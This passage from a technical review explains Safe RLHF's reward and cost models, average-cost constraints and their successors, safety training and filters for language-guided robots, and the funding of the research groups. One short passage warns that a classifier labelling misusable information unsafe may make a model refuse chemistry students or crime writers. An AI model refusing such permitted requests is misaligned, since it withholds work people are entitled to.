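Safe RLHF relies on human judgements of safety and harm where a car would use a distance sensor. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the data. They agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 61 per cent of the time on which of two answers was more harmful, when guessing would give about 50 per cent. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may narrow the range of preferences in the data.

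### The reward model and the cost model

Dai and colleagues train two networks on the labels, each starting from LLaMA-7B. Both read a prompt x and a response y and output a single number. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings, using a standard formula for comparisons:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The model predicts that people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 95 per cent of the time if A scores 3 points higher.

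The cost model C needs more than this, because the formula depends only on differences. Adding 10 to every cost would leave all predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine which costs are acceptable. Dai and colleagues therefore use a loss with two parts. For a pair in which annotators ranked A as more harmful than B, it is

−ln σ(C(A) − C(B)) − [ ln σ(s_A·C(A)) + ln σ(s_B·C(B)) ]

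where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first part rewards the right order. The part in brackets pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

Suppose A is harmful with a cost of 2 and B is harmless with a cost of −1. The two parts are then 0.05 and 0.44. If both costs rise by 2, the first part stays at 0.05, but the second rises to 1.33 because B's cost of 1 now classes it as harmful. The second part therefore makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful.

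On test data from all three rounds of the experiment, a cost model trained on the combined data put 86 per cent of responses on the correct side of zero and ranked 70 per cent of pairs correctly.

### From every response to an average

With the two models in place, Dai and colleagues first state the problem in a strict form:

maximise the average of R(x, y) subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

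This is the counterpart of a statewise constraint, applied to complete responses. The problem is in some ways easier than driving. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and adding a token changes the state in a completely predictable way. A language model can also stop immediately, which a car cannot, and stopping usually keeps a response harmless if it has been harmless so far. The hard part is recognising harm, so computing a feasible set would add little.

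Dai and colleagues say that standard reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the strict constraint. One reason is that a language model chooses each token at random from a distribution that gives every token some probability, however small. It could therefore produce almost any text, including harmful ones. They replace the constraint with a limit on the average:

maximise the average of R(x, y) subject to average of C(x, y) ≤ limit

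In the first round of training, the limit on the average cost is 0. Suppose the model's responses to four prompts have costs of −3, −3, −3 and +5. The average is −1, so the model meets the constraint although one response in four is harmful. In the second and third rounds the limit is −3, which this model would not meet. A model with costs of −6, −6, −6 and +5 would meet it, with an average of −3.25, although the same share of its responses is harmful.

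This relaxation is looser than the usual one in robotics, where crashes have a positive cost and nothing has a negative cost, so limiting the average cost also limits how often crashes happen. In Safe RLHF, costs can be negative, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. The limit therefore does not bound the probability of harmful responses, although Dai and colleagues introduce it as a way to control that probability. For example, four responses with costs of 1, 1, 1 and −5 have an average cost of −0.5, even though three of them are harmful. This makes the Tsinghua group's objection to average costs apply more strongly here.

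### Updating the model and the multiplier

Training alternates between the language model and a Lagrange multiplier λ. In each step the language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the complete answers. PPO then changes the language model to increase

(R − λ·C) / (1 + λ)

Helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight when λ = 1, and harmlessness has three quarters of the weight when λ = 3. Another term penalises the model for moving far from its starting version, which helps keep it from producing text that scores well only because of errors in the two scoring models.

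Next, the algorithm compares a running average of the costs with the limit and updates the multiplier:

new ln λ = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

λ starts at 1, and the learning rate α is 0.01. If the average cost in the first round is 5, ln λ rises by 0.05 and λ becomes 1.05. If it is −5, λ falls to 0.95. Because the update works on the logarithm, λ stays positive.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

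Dai and colleagues applied the whole procedure to Alpaca-7B three times. In each round they generated new responses, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model with new prompts and added the successful attacks to the training data. They called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

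Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. The group also compared the models in pairs and calculated Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The table shows Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +364 | +238 |
| GPT-4 | +245 | +268 |

A lead of 238 points means winning about 80 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 364 means winning about 89 per cent. The model therefore did not become safer just by refusing to answer.

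These results reflect the whole procedure, including new prompts and labels in each round, so they do not isolate the effect of the constraint. Dai and colleagues came closer to isolating it with a fixed-weight comparison, in which they trained models on R − ν·C with seven constant values of ν, from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and values of 5 or more did the reverse. Even the two values in between, 1 and 2, improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4.

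In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should favour the same model. The multiplier removes the need to search for that value, and changing the weight during training may also help. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the seven values tested are far apart.

Labelling helpfulness and safety separately also seems to have helped. Annotators agreed on 69 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 67 per cent for safety, but on only 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. In the BeaverTails experiments, GPT-4 judged a Safe RLHF model more harmless than Alpaca-7B in 83 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 69 per cent for a model trained on a single mixed ranking, and 59 per cent when the group replaced the cost model with the average output of 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm.

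These results date from 2023 and come from a model that was small even then. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations. Later researchers have mostly kept the separate reward and cost models but changed the constraint or how they enforce it.

### Putting the limit back on each response

The most direct criticism came a year later from Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) at ShanghaiTech University, the Chinese company SenseTime and Washington State University. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls the problem "safety compensation", meaning that safe responses make up for unsafe ones in the average.

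Their remedy, RePO, replaces each cost with max(C, 0) before averaging. Costs of −3, −3, −3 and +5 become 0, 0, 0 and 5, which average 1.25. This average can be zero only if no response has a positive cost, so a limit of zero restores the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up. During training, the algorithm optimizes only helpfulness on responses that the cost model scores as safe. On the others, it also applies a penalty, whose weight can rise up to a cap but never falls.

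Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B and on the smaller but newer Llama3.2-3B. They used the Peking group's data and its published reward and cost models.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model (%) | Safe according to GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
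| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Supervised only | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B has an average cost far below zero, but that average hides the almost one in ten responses whose cost is positive. RePO cuts that share by more than half but does not eliminate it, so it aims for the strict constraint without guaranteeing it.

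The figures in the fourth column come from the same cost model that RePO trains against, so they may overstate how safe the responses are. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe, as the last column shows, but it judged a partly different set of prompts, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The 2.45 per cent that crowdworkers found harmful in 2023 also depends on the prompts and on who decided what was harmful.

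Another way to protect each response is to control how the language model writes without changing the model itself. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called InferenceGuard. They work at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, Imperial College London and University College London. Yang had earlier studied at both universities and worked for Huawei in Britain.

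InferenceGuard gives each response a safety budget, subtracts costs from it as the text grows, and treats the remaining budget as part of the state. Exhausting the budget incurs a penalty that is infinite in theory and very large in practice. With a budget of 2 and no discounting, successive passages costing 0.5, 1 and 1 would exceed the budget at the third passage, so the algorithm should choose another continuation. Costs cannot be negative, so harmless text later in a response cannot restore the budget used by dangerous text earlier.

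This is the same technique that turns a car battery's charge into a statewise constraint. It comes from Sauté RL, a 2022 method for ordinary safe RL that OmniSafe includes. Two of its inventors, Jun Wang and Haitham Bou Ammar, also worked on InferenceGuard. Safe RL thus reached language models by a second route, though this one also draws on Peking University's work, because InferenceGuard's tests use the Beaver models.

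Under the theorem, responses are safe with probability one if the algorithm finds a policy with finite expected cost in the problem with the infinite penalty. In practice, the algorithm searches a limited number of continuations, using a small network to predict how each will turn out. The share of safe responses was 100 per cent for Beaver-v3, which was already safe in most cases, and 91 per cent for Alpaca-7B. The theorem covers single responses, which Safe RLHF does not, but the Alpaca-7B result shows that the practical search does not always meet the theorem's guarantee.

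### Stronger guarantees for the average

Other researchers still constrain the average cost but try to make the check more reliable. Dai and colleagues estimate the average from samples during training, and such an estimate can fall within the permitted level by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a statistical test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Most of the team is at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and one co-author is at Sony AI. They set aside some prompts, train the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, and calculate an upper confidence limit for its average cost on the held-out prompts. If that limit is above the permitted level, the algorithm returns no model.

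If a model's responses have costs of −3, −3, −3 and +5 in equal proportion, and the permitted average is 0, whether the model passes can depend on how many responses are tested. With 16 responses in these proportions, the upper 95 per cent limit on the average is about 0.57, so the model fails. With 400, the limit is −0.71, which is enough to show that the average is below 0, so the model passes even though one response in four is still harmful.

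Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, leaving out the part of the loss that uses the safety labels. Comparisons do not determine which cost counts as zero, so a confident statement that the average cost is below zero is hard to interpret.

A later method, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu and others, 2026), compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. It aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means the new model must be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. Suppose the reference has costs of −3, −3, −3 and +5. A new model with costs of −10, −10, −10 and +6 has a much lower average but fails, because it sometimes exceeds 5.5 and the reference never does. The condition restores some protection against rare, severe harm. But it is only as strict as the reference, so a reference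 that is harmful in a quarter of cases allows the new model to be harmful just as often.

Safe RLHF also lacked a proof that training converges. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two related algorithms that work directly from human preferences, without separate reward and cost models. The algorithms also cover conversations that can continue indefinitely, which Dai and colleagues had left for future work.

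Convergence says nothing about the models that appear along the way. While the multiplier adjusts, training can pass through versions that break the limit, and people may have to read their responses in order to label them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address this problem. They work at four American universities: Rensselaer, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Purdue. Their objective is

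expected helpfulness + η · ln(margin)

where the margin is the distance between the model's expected harmlessness and the required minimum, and η is a small constant. As the margin shrinks, the push away from the boundary grows: at a margin of 0.02 it is ten times as strong as at 0.2. The algorithm estimates the margin cautiously and limits each step so that it cannot cross the boundary.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every model used in training keeps its averages within the limits, including models run only to collect feedback. In their experiments, a method with a Lagrange multiplier repeatedly broke the limit, although it came closer to the best possible reward. The proof requires a starting model that already meets every limit with some margin. Alpaca-7B would not have met this requirement under the limits of Safe RLHF, because its average cost was well above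 zero in the tests by Peng and colleagues. The proof also requires many human judgements, because one term in the bound on their number grows with the eighth power of the required accuracy. Halving the permitted error multiplies that term by 256.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the average constraint of Safe RLHF when the model is used, instead of during training. Three of the researchers are at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and one is independent. They prove that, for fixed reward and cost models, the best solution needs only one constant value of λ, which they find by a simple search on a small set of prompts. The unchanged language model then writes several responses, and the program picks the one with the highest R − λ·C. Suppose a harmful response has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a harmless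 one has a reward of 3 and a cost of −3. With λ = 0.5, they score 5.5 and 4.5, so the program picks the harmful response. With λ = 1, they score 3 and 6, so it picks the harmless one. The method takes less computation than retraining, but it does not restore the limit on single responses, so it still returns a harmful response if all the candidates are harmful.

### How far to trust a learned cost

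Even a perfect guarantee about C(x, y) protects users only as well as C detects harm. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology in the United States, with a co-author at the Heritage Institute of Technology in Kolkata, India, tested this in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025). They found that the cost model of Safe RLHF reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. For example, it rated as unsafe a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. It also rated as unsafe a refusal that called hacking into government databases through social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

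Pandit and colleagues attribute the misclassifications to the comparisons in the loss. When two responses are both harmless, the loss still pushes up the cost of the less harmless one, perhaps past zero. They argue that comparisons overwhelm the safety labels because five responses yield ten comparisons and only five labels. This argument does not fit Dai and colleagues' published loss, which includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so five responses contribute 20 label terms rather than five. The misclassified examples are stronger evidence than this count, and they are consistent with the cost model's measured accuracy of about 86 per cent.

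Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on safety labels alone. It scores each response from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). They also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average score exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a penalty weight of 100 ensures that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. They state that this enforces safety on average, not for each response.

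Their choice of scores nevertheless restores a limit on how often the classifier's verdict can be "unsafe", though they do not emphasise this. Since no score is negative, safe responses cannot build up credit. If the average score is at most 0.1, at most one response in five can score above 0.5. The average in Safe RLHF does not provide such a limit. In human comparisons, evaluators preferred the new method about 60 per cent of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

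The classifier may teach a model to refuse requests from a chemistry student or a crime writer, because Pandit and colleagues label information as unsafe if someone could misuse it, whatever the user's purpose. This rule does make labelling more consistent.

The Peking group has extended its approach to models that also process images, and SafeVLA applies it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In *Safe RLHF-V*, a project with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the separate preferences, the average constraint and the Lagrange multiplier. They found that annotators noticed different things in the same image and often disagreed about whether a response was safe, so they replaced the simple harmful label with minor, moderate and severe levels of harm. Training was also highly unstable, so they bounded the safety budget to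 steady it. They report gains of 34.2 per cent in safety and 34.3 per cent in helpfulness.

They combine this training with a separate model, Beaver-Guard-V, that checks each response and has the language model write a new one if it finds harm. This resembles the safety filter of control theory and, unlike the average constraint, applies to every response. Up to five rounds of checking improved safety by an average of 40.9 per cent. In tests, Beaver-Guard-V caught 87 per cent of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of harmless ones, whereas a CBF with an accurate model of the car would miss none.

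## Safety training for robots that follow language

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "find a bed", and outputs a robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) traces the approach to the RT series of models, which represented movements as tokens so that a model could produce them much as a language model produces words. A VLA model can attempt tasks that nobody programmed individually, but it works from images, and most guarantees in control theory require exact positions and speeds.

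Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University applied constrained reinforcement learning to a robot model that follows language instructions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) adapts the training method of Safe RLHF and uses the group's OmniSafe library. Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai and Yang worked on both SafeVLA and Safe RLHF. The team started from SPOC, a model trained to imitate expert runs in simulated houses. SPOC uses images from two cameras and the last 100 steps to choose one of 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimetres, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, or picking something up.

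### Five hazards and their costs

Zhang and colleagues wrote down five kinds of unsafe behaviour and a short program to detect each one in the simulator.

| Hazard | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a place where it can reach few of the surrounding points |
| Blind spot | The robot hits an object that it saw earlier but no longer sees |
| Fragile collection | The robot touches and disturbs an object in a dense cluster |
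| Critical point | The robot disturbs an object that a slight push would move |
| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches and disturbs an object on a list that includes gas and handsaws |

The program assigns a cost of 1 to each violation. It can detect corner and equipment violations from a single step. The other three types depend on a sequence of events, so it assigns the cost to the last step of the sequence.

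These programs use information that only a simulator has. To find critical points, for instance, the simulator gives every object a small push, records which ones move, and puts them all back. The programs also simplify the hazards they are named after. The one for fragile collections measures how densely objects are packed, not whether they can break, so a heap of cushions could count as much as a group of wine glasses.

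A robot can learn to avoid these hazards only if it meets them often enough in training. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 3D objects, and made narrow corners, crowded shelves and similar dangers common. When they trained the model in simple one-room scenes without these dangers, it completed fewer tasks and averaged 5.01 violations per run in the navigation test, compared with 1.85 after the full training.

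### Training under a limit on total cost

The problem is a CMDP in which the robot earns reward for carrying out the instruction. The general formulation allows a separate limit for each hazard, but the training procedure adds the five costs together and uses one limit b and one Lagrange multiplier λ. After each batch of runs, the multiplier changes by

new λ = λ + 0.035 · (average cost − b)

Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit, b, to 20 per cent of the cost that remained after ordinary reinforcement learning. For the navigation task that cost was 11.6, so b was about 2.32. The multiplier, λ, starts at 0.001, which gives safety almost no weight at first. If the average cost is 10, a single update raises λ to 0.27. In the navigation task, the cost usually fell below the limit within about one million of the 15 million training steps, and the remaining steps mainly improved task performance.

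The team tested the model in houses it had not seen, on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one, which combines the two. FLaRe trains the same starting model by reinforcement learning for task success alone, and a variant of it subtracts the safety cost from the reward. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the average number of violations per run.

| Method | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
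|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 43.0 | 13.50 | 86.0 | 10.29 | 14.0 | 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 82.2 | 12.36 | 91.2 | 7.08 | 60.5 | 43.36 |
| FLaRe with penalty | 75.0 | 4.76 | 91.8 | 7.50 | 45.0 | 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5 | 1.85 | 92.8 | 0.37 | 63.7 | 8.08 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA's cost was 83.58 per cent lower than FLaRe's. This matches the reduction in total cost across the three tasks. Fetching accounts for more than two thirds of FLaRe's total, but the reduction doesn't depend on that task alone, since it ranges from 81 to 95 per cent on the individual tasks. SafeVLA's average success rate was also about three percentage points higher. In a separate test, none of the fixed penalties that met the cost limit achieved as high a success rate as the adjustable multiplier.

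There is much less evidence from physical robots. The team ran the pick-up task on a two-armed robot and published videos of it avoiding obstacles, but did not report success or violation rates. To make the transfer work, they used other models to turn the camera images into object positions.

### Unfamiliar houses and impossible tasks

Changing the look of the simulated houses made the robot less safe. In the navigation task, the average cost rose to 2.49 with different lighting, 2.98 with different materials, 3.10 with different colours, and 3.21 with all three, all above the training limit of 2.32. In the fetch task, different colours raised the cost to 15.3. These costs are still far below FLaRe's under normal conditions, which supports the claim that the robot's learned caution carries over to new conditions. However, training enforces the limit only for the conditions the robot trains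 in, so the cost can exceed it in others.

Zhang and colleagues also tested both methods on instructions the robot had almost no chance of completing. SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations per run and FLaRe 71.7, mostly because FLaRe's robot kept colliding with things while making no progress. SafeVLA's robot tended to explore for a while and then stop.

Another test adds little new evidence because it mostly recounted collisions that the original five programs already detected. The team had GPT-4 propose five new hazards, including walls, doorways and falling objects, but the original programs had flagged at least 95 per cent of the violations in each new category. SafeVLA averaged 0.53 violations on this test, compared with FLaRe's 11.14.

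### What the average permits

The SafeVLA paper claims "strong safety assurance", including against rare and extreme failures. Its method constrains expected cost, so the assurance comes from test results. Unlike the constraint in Safe RLHF, this one limits how often very unsafe runs happen. If the true average is at most 2.32 violations per run, at most about 23 per cent of runs can have ten or more. However, the same limit allows two violations in every run.

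Adding the five costs together also lets a decrease in one hazard offset an increase in another. Corners and blind spots account for 92 per cent of SafeVLA's remaining cost. Zhang and colleagues report substantial reductions in every category, which is true relative to SPOC, but violations involving dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 per run with FLaRe to 0.065 with SafeVLA. That would be 4 and 13 violations in 200 runs, so chance may explain part of the difference, but nothing in the training objective prevents such a trade-off. Touching a gas canister adds the same cost as bumping into a wall in a narrow corner. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their costs ignore severity and suggest adding weights.

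They also report that SafeVLA eliminated runs with a cost above 10, but this cannot be true of the fetch task with different colours, where the average cost was 15.3. Their claim that safety is largely independent of task success is also weak. The correlation between cost and success was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.014. They treat this as no correlation because they set the significance threshold at 1 per cent. At the more common threshold of 5 per cent, they would have concluded that runs with higher costs fail more often.

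Zhang and colleagues propose that future work limit the average over the worst few per cent of runs. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026), of the Indian Institute of Science and Microsoft Research, make a larger change and replace the average with HJ reachability. Their algorithm trains a safety value function alongside the robot's policy and uses it to decide where training should pursue reward and where it should pursue only safety. Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua used a safety value function in much the same way in 2022.

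Tayal and Nambi have no formula for h, the distance to a violation, so they use a vision-language model to estimate it from each camera image. The model answers questions such as how near the closest obstacle is and how much room the robot has. Across five test environments, they report 57 per cent lower safety cost than SafeVLA and success rates 13 percentage points higher. They do not claim a safety guarantee, because the learned function contains errors.

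### Written rules and human intent

Zhang and colleagues call their method "safety alignment" and write about aligning models with human values. They cite work on RLHF, on provoking harmful answers from language models, and on safe control for robots. But human judgement enters SafeVLA's safety training only through the five hazards and the cost limit. Nobody compares the robot's runs or labels them as harmful, whereas crowdworkers did this with text for Safe RLHF.

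Human intent enters SafeVLA through the instruction. SPOC had already learned from expert runs what instructions mean, and the reward for completing tasks reinforces this. The safety costs, however, do not depend on the instruction. When Zhang and colleagues garbled the instructions, success in the navigation task fell from 86.5 to 29.6 per cent, while the average cost rose only to 2.55. A robot that misunderstands its user can therefore still count as fairly safe. A robot that fetches a handsaw would violate the rule on dangerous equipment, even if its user had asked for one. Alignment in SafeVLA mostly means obeying written physical constraints while carrying out a request.

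Researchers at Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence separate the two problems more clearly in *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 75 simulated tasks. Sixty concern physical safety, such as keeping clear of a moving human hand that holds an object. The other 15 are closer to what alignment researchers study. In these, the model has to refuse malicious instructions, foresee physical hazards or notice a subtle trap in the wording. Cui and colleagues tested eight VLA models on the physical tasks and two different models, built to reason about robot tasks, on the remaining 15, so their results do not show whether one system can handle both kinds.

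### A barrier function between the model and the robot arm

A different Tsinghua group, in the Department of Automation, left the VLA model unchanged and added a safety filter after it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, worked with the company TetraBOT and Alibaba's DAMO Academy. Their system, AEGIS, uses a CBF to keep a robot's gripper away from an obstacle. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
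2. A detection model finds this object in the image, and depth cameras turn its outline into a cloud of 3D points.
3. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points. A second ellipsoid of fixed size represents the gripper.
4. The filter replaces the VLA model's action with the closest one that meets the CBF condition.

The first step deals with which objects to treat as obstacles, a choice that ordinary CBFs leave to the engineer. A robot has to touch the bowl it is picking up, so a filter that treated every object as an obstacle would make the task impossible.

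The CBF is the distance h between the two ellipsoids, and the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −10·h

The filter lets the gripper approach the carton at up to 20 centimetres per second when it is 2 centimetres away, and at up to 5 centimetres per second when it is 5 millimetres away. In the simulator, an action of size 1 moves the gripper at 20 centimetres per second, so the filter would leave that action unchanged until the gap falls below 2 centimetres and cut it to a quarter at 5 millimetres. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

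Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents. They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, their own benchmark of 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles. The filter raised the share of runs that a VLA model called π0.5 completed without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the robot no longer knocked things over in front of its target.

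Collisions still occurred in 31 per cent of runs because the assumptions of the proof often failed. Hu and colleagues blame misidentified obstacles, inaccurate positions and filtering that removed too many points. To remove stray measurements, their program discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre, which can also cut off part of the real obstacle. The safety filter protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can hit something.

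In the AEGIS paper, Hu and colleagues cite almost only work on control theory, robotics and VLA models, including the CBF survey by Ames and colleagues and work on Nagumo's theorem. They cite nothing on RLHF or language-model alignment, and they do not cite the reachability work of Tsinghua's vehicle group. SafeVLA is the only cited work framed as alignment research, and they cite it mainly to argue that training treats safety as a soft objective.

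### Filters and training compared

Another Peking University group tested both approaches on SafeLIBERO while developing *SafeDojo* (2026), a method that trains a VLA model inside a video predictor, so training requires no real collisions. It limits average predicted cost with a Lagrange multiplier. All methods in the table started from the same model, already trained on collision-free demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot completed its task without a collision.

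| Method | Obstacle near the target | Obstacle on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| AEGIS | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| SafeVLA | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| SafeDojo | 53.3 | 49.6 |

Here the filter made the results worse. A likely reason, which Hu and colleagues describe, is that the filter can push the arm into positions that the VLA model rarely saw in training, where the model may behave erratically. Their tests used a different VLA model, so a filter's benefit seems to depend on how well the model recovers from corrections. Training also has limits. With obstacles near the target, about one in six of SafeDojo's successful runs still included a collision. Its developers note that meeting the cost limit in predicted video does not show that the robot meets it in use.

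Researchers at three American universities have since extended the filter to the whole arm and any object it holds. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety rate of 97.4 per cent on SafeLIBERO, but the robot completed its task safely in only 59.4 per cent of runs. The proof does not cover the moment of grasping, when the held object may already be too close to something else.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, October 2026) addresses actions that are safe now but leave the robot unable to finish its task safely. The method ranks a VLA model's candidate actions partly by an estimate of how likely the model is to finish the task safely afterwards. This resembles asking whether a state lies in a policy's own feasible set, but it also requires the robot to reach its goal. The team came from two Huawei research centres, with co-authors at universities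 in Berlin and London, and included Haitham Bou Ammar, who had worked on the language-model method InferenceGuard.

On six versions of the SafeVLA benchmark, the method reduced average cost by between 1.9 and 57.5 per cent and changed success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points. To save computation, it compares alternatives only when a warning signal suggests the model's chosen action is risky. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the signal misses a dead end, the robot takes the model's chosen action without considering any other.

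## Who pays for the work

In their 2022 paper on reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues list four Chinese state grants. Three are from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, and one is from the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2030 programme on new-generation AI. They also thank the joint centre that Tsinghua and Toyota run for AI in automated vehicles, and Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company that makes chips and software for assisted driving.

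Yu and colleagues give grant numbers without titles or amounts. In an NSFC grant number, the first digit stands for the department, the next two for the year of the award, and the fourth for the type of grant. Grant 52072213 is therefore a general grant from 2020, awarded by the engineering and materials department. For this grant, at least, the Tsinghua researchers competed with other engineers. Computer science and automation belong to the information sciences department, whose numbers begin with 6.

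The other two numbers begin with U, which marks a joint fund that NSFC finances with a partner, such as a company, a province or a government agency. Yu and colleagues do not name the partners. One of the numbers, U20A201622, has one more digit than the other and is probably a misprint, so a reader cannot trace that grant.

Only the Toyota centre is named for a purpose narrower than AI in general. The ministry's grant number, 2021AAA0150000, reveals only a year. The acknowledgement credits Horizon Robotics with "support", which could mean money, chips, data or its engineers' time.

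### A paper without company money

Southwest University's 2020 paper on training a controller together with its barrier certificate has a longer list of funders, none of them companies. Zhao and colleagues list each co-author's support separately. The table sorts the funding entries from both papers, with NSFC grant types identified by the pattern of the grant numbers.

| Source | Tsinghua (2022) | Southwest University (2020) |
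|---|---|---|
| NSFC general grants | 1 | 3 |
| NSFC joint funds | 2 | 0 |
| NSFC grants for young researchers | 0 | 2 |
| NSFC key projects | 0 | 1 |
| NSFC international cooperation | 0 | 1 |
| National AI programme | 1 | 0 |
| Guangdong province | 0 | 2 |
| State key laboratory | 0 | 1 |
| University funds | 0 | 3 |
| Companies and company centres | 2 | 0 |

All seven NSFC grants in the Southwest paper came from NSFC's information sciences department. All the funding the paper lists is Chinese public money, although two of the five co-authors, Taolue Chen and Jim Woodcock, had posts in Britain. Chen lists an NSFC grant, two grants from Guangdong and one from a state key laboratory's scheme for researchers overseas. NSFC normally pays its grants to institutions in China, so he was probably a member of a project based there. Woodcock lists a research grant from Southwest University.

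Funders usually require acknowledgements and can check them, so an acknowledgement is good evidence that a funder gave some support. It is weak evidence of what the money was for, because Chinese funders judge projects partly by publications. Researchers therefore have a reason to list every grant whose subject is close enough, and one paper can count towards several projects. In both papers, the researchers describe at least some of their support as partial, but they do not say what each grant paid for or whether any funder had asked for this particular result.

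Acknowledgements can also omit sources of support. Jianyu Chen, a co-author of the Tsinghua paper, is also affiliated with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, which may have paid part of Chen's salary but does not appear in the acknowledgements. Papers anywhere seldom acknowledge salaries or laboratory space, so a tally of grants misses much of a group's support. Two papers are also too few to show how either group is funded.

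### How the money reaches a group

NSFC's general grants give researchers the most freedom. Applicants propose their own subjects, and other scientists in the same discipline judge the proposals. For key projects, NSFC first publishes a list of fields. Grants for young researchers, now called Category C of NSFC's youth fund, work like general grants but are open only to people early in their careers. Categories A and B are more selective and serve as talent schemes, because they recognise a person and bring prestige that universities consider in promotions.

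NSFC is funding nearly 70,000 projects this year, with a jump in the number for young scientists, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). A group can thus build up several small grants over the years, as the Southwest researchers did.

Universities run their own talent schemes, and Yaodong Yang's post at Peking University, Boya Assistant Professor, is named after one. Southwest University funded Xia Zeng's work with central government money and Zhiming Liu's with a "capacity development" grant.

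Joint funds with companies give the researcher less choice. In *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026), a call for projects that companies co-finance, NSFC says the research should serve urgent needs of industry. The call lists each topic under the company that wants it. The first, from China National Petroleum Corporation, is on controlling the structure and properties of a family of plastics. Projects run for four years. Ordinary ones receive about 2.6 million yuan each for direct costs, and larger, "integrated" ones receive about 10 million. A researcher may apply for or hold only one such project at a time.

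The national AI programme is more prescriptive still. Its office writes a set of tasks with targets, and an application has to cover every target of the task it addresses. The office's notice of June 2026 sets out the rules:

- a team normally has at most ten institutions and splits the project into at most five parts
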